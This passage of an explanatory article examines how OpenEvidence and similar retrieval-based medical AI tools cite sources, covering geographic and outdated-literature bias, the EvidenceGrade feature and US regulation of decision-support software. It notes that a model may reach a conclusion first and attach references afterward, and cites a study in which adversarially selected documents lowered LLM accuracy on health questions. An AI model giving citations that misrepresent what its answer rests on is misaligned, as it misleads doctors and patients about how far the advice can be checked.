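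Benjamin and colleagues warn that their study is exploratory and cannot establish why this happened. The search may have returned only American papers, or the model may have relied on what it learned from mostly American texts and then cited papers to match. Adding African guidelines to the collection should bring malaria into the answer if the search was the cause, but might not if the model was.

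Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, studied a different kind of error by giving OpenEvidence 60 written cases from a test in which ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution.

### When new trials overturn a treatment

The age of the literature can distort a reference list as much as its geography. Sensible Medicine cites an estimate that about 13% of the articles on medical practice in one year of NEJM reported a reversal, in which an accepted treatment proved no better than what it had replaced, or worse. After a reversal, most of the available papers still support the old treatment at first, as happened with stents after the COURAGE trial.

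Similarity search carries this imbalance into the answer. Suppose 44 papers match a question about stents for stable angina equally well. Forty older ones support stents, and four report new trials that found no benefit. If the search in effect picks five of the 44 at random, the chance that it misses all four new papers is

C(40, 5) / C(44, 5) = 658,008 / 1,086,008 ≈ 0.61

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k papers from n. In three cases out of five, the LLM would receive no sign of the reversal, and even faithful citations would lead to outdated advice.

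Retrieving 20 papers instead of five cuts the chance of missing all the new ones to about 8%. But on average the LLM would then receive 18 papers in favour of stents and two against, and would still have to give the two more weight.

A developer can also give newer papers a higher score. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, rank each paper by

S = 0.7 M + 0.3 t

Here t runs from 0 for the oldest paper found to 1 for the newest. M is 0.7 times the paper's similarity to the question, minus 0.3 times its similarity to the other paper most like it, so near-duplicates score lower. Suppose an older paper has M = 0.325 and t = 0.8, and a new trial has M = 0.320 and t = 1. The new trial ranks first because it scores 0.524 and the older paper scores 0.468.

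However, a weak study from the same year would get the same bonus as a large trial. Sensible Medicine therefore recommends that developers also weigh study design, sample size and source credibility. In its reply to the reader, OpenEvidence claimed to do much of this. An independent test could check whether the service reports each reversal on a list of known ones. Very recent reversals would be the hardest cases, because the older papers still dominate.

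### Where the 20% figure comes from

Sensible Medicine reports that contradictory documents can reduce accuracy by up to 20%. That figure also comes from the paper by Javadi and colleagues, but the 20% drop in the paper is not a drop in accuracy.

The five LLMs answered standard questions about medicines from PubMed abstracts, and the researchers compared the answers with the Australian consumer leaflets. One measure, ROUGE-1, reflects how many words an answer shares with the leaflet. The 20% drop was in the ROUGE-1 score of the LLM Mixtral, which fell from 0.163 with the five abstracts that ranked highest on the formula above to 0.131 with the five that contradicted the others most.

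Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a medical answer is right. An answer based on research abstracts would score lower if it used "hypertension" where the leaflet has "high blood pressure", yet a wrong dose would count as only one mismatched word. The paper's other measures don't count factual errors or how often an answer hides a conflict between its sources.

The paper also gives an average drop of 18.2%, but its own table of results implies a smaller one.

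| Abstracts given to the LLM | Average ROUGE-1, five LLMs | Change from highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.131 | – |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 | −9% |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 | −13% |

Most of the drop occurred even with the abstracts that contradicted the others least, probably because the researchers chose both lower-scoring sets for their level of contradiction rather than for how well they matched the question. The difference between those two sets, about 4%, is a better estimate of the effect of contradiction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that contradictory documents harm accuracy.

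Stronger evidence suggests that documents supporting the wrong side can make answers worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), three LLMs scored 91% to 93% on neutrally worded health questions with helpful documents, 86% to 95% with no documents, and 58% to 64% with harmful ones. Outdated papers are rarely as one-sided as documents selected for being harmful, so a medical reversal would probably have a smaller effect.

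### EvidenceGrade: a letter for each cited paper

In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the papers an answer cites. OpenEvidence (2026) explains that AI summaries tend to gloss over differences in quality between sources, such as that between a randomised, placebo-controlled trial and a small observational study.

According to TechTarget, the feature first checks whether the question can be reduced to a clear claim that evidence could settle. It skips requests for summaries or simple definitions. It then grades each paper from A to D for quality, certainty and relevance. An A can indicate a rigorous systematic review, and a D can indicate animal or other preclinical data that a doctor should not rely on.

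The grades address a weakness of reference lists, which number a mouse study and a large trial in the same way. A doctor with two minutes can read a letter grade but cannot appraise a paper. The grades also cover part of what Peng and Feng ask of a source, mainly study design.

The method builds on GRADE, the framework that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use. But GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together, and considers, among other things, whether the studies agree. Grading each paper separately does not show whether the papers agree. In the stent example, a careful systematic review from before the new trials might still earn an A, and a doctor who saw four A-rated papers for stents and one against could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

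A single evidence scale suits diagnosis less well than treatment. The best evidence for a very rare disease may be a few case reports, which would presumably get a low grade on a scale that ranks systematic reviews highest. That grade would correctly reflect how little is known about the disease, but neither a low grade nor an A shows whether the diagnosis is right.

OpenEvidence describes the grading feature as "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers". A paper can earn an A without supporting the sentence that cites it. The company describes the graded papers as "used to inform" the answer, but the grades don't show whether they were. A grade depends on the paper and the question, so it would be the same if the model had written the answer from memory.

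The company's announcement gives no results on how often its grades match those of human experts. Independent researchers could test this fairly easily against Cochrane reviews, which already contain GRADE ratings by trained reviewers. They could also check whether a low grade makes doctors more cautious and whether a high grade makes them less likely to open the paper.

### Does a reference list allow independent review?

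In the United States, whether a clinician can check a program's advice partly determines how the program is regulated. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records, published studies or guidelines. It must support health professionals in decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

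If software fails any of these conditions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a medical device. Whether a reference list satisfies the fourth condition depends largely on what "basis" means.

It could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation, which is the corroborative sense of attribution that Buchmann and Gurevych prefer for citations. A doctor who finds the recommended dose in a cited guideline has reviewed the grounds for that dose, even if the dose came from the model's training. For a simple question like this, a reference list with working links seems to be enough.

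The basis could also mean whatever led the software to its recommendation. MYCIN could show this because it displayed the rules it had run. When a model gives a reference list, it may have reached its conclusion first and added the references afterward, so the list can't show what led to the conclusion. In this sense of basis, an LLM that uses parametric memory would have great difficulty meeting the condition, as would almost every system described in the earlier sections.

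The FDA's 2022 guidance on the condition, which the agency revised in January 2026, recommended that developers not only provide references but also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it did in clinical validation. It also recommended that the software point out when relevant patient information is missing. OpenEvidence has published little of this information, although it may have given more to hospitals or the FDA.

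Even the first, more lenient meaning is hard to satisfy for a diagnosis. A doctor in Kenya who checked every reference for the child with a fever might confirm each statement and still find nothing about malaria. To review the basis for a list of possible diagnoses, the doctor would need to know which diseases the system considered, which of the patient's findings it used and why it ranked the diseases as it did. Doctors also have to check the references, and the few studies of how they treat citations give little reason to assume they usually do.

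Doctors who type their own questions into OpenEvidence know what they told it, but that may change as it moves into electronic health records. New York's Mount Sinai hospitals announced in March 2026 that they would add it to theirs. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in December the company began offering it for any records system in the country. If the software takes findings from the record, it could overlook a recent trip abroad mentioned in an old note, and the references would not show the doctor that it had been missed.
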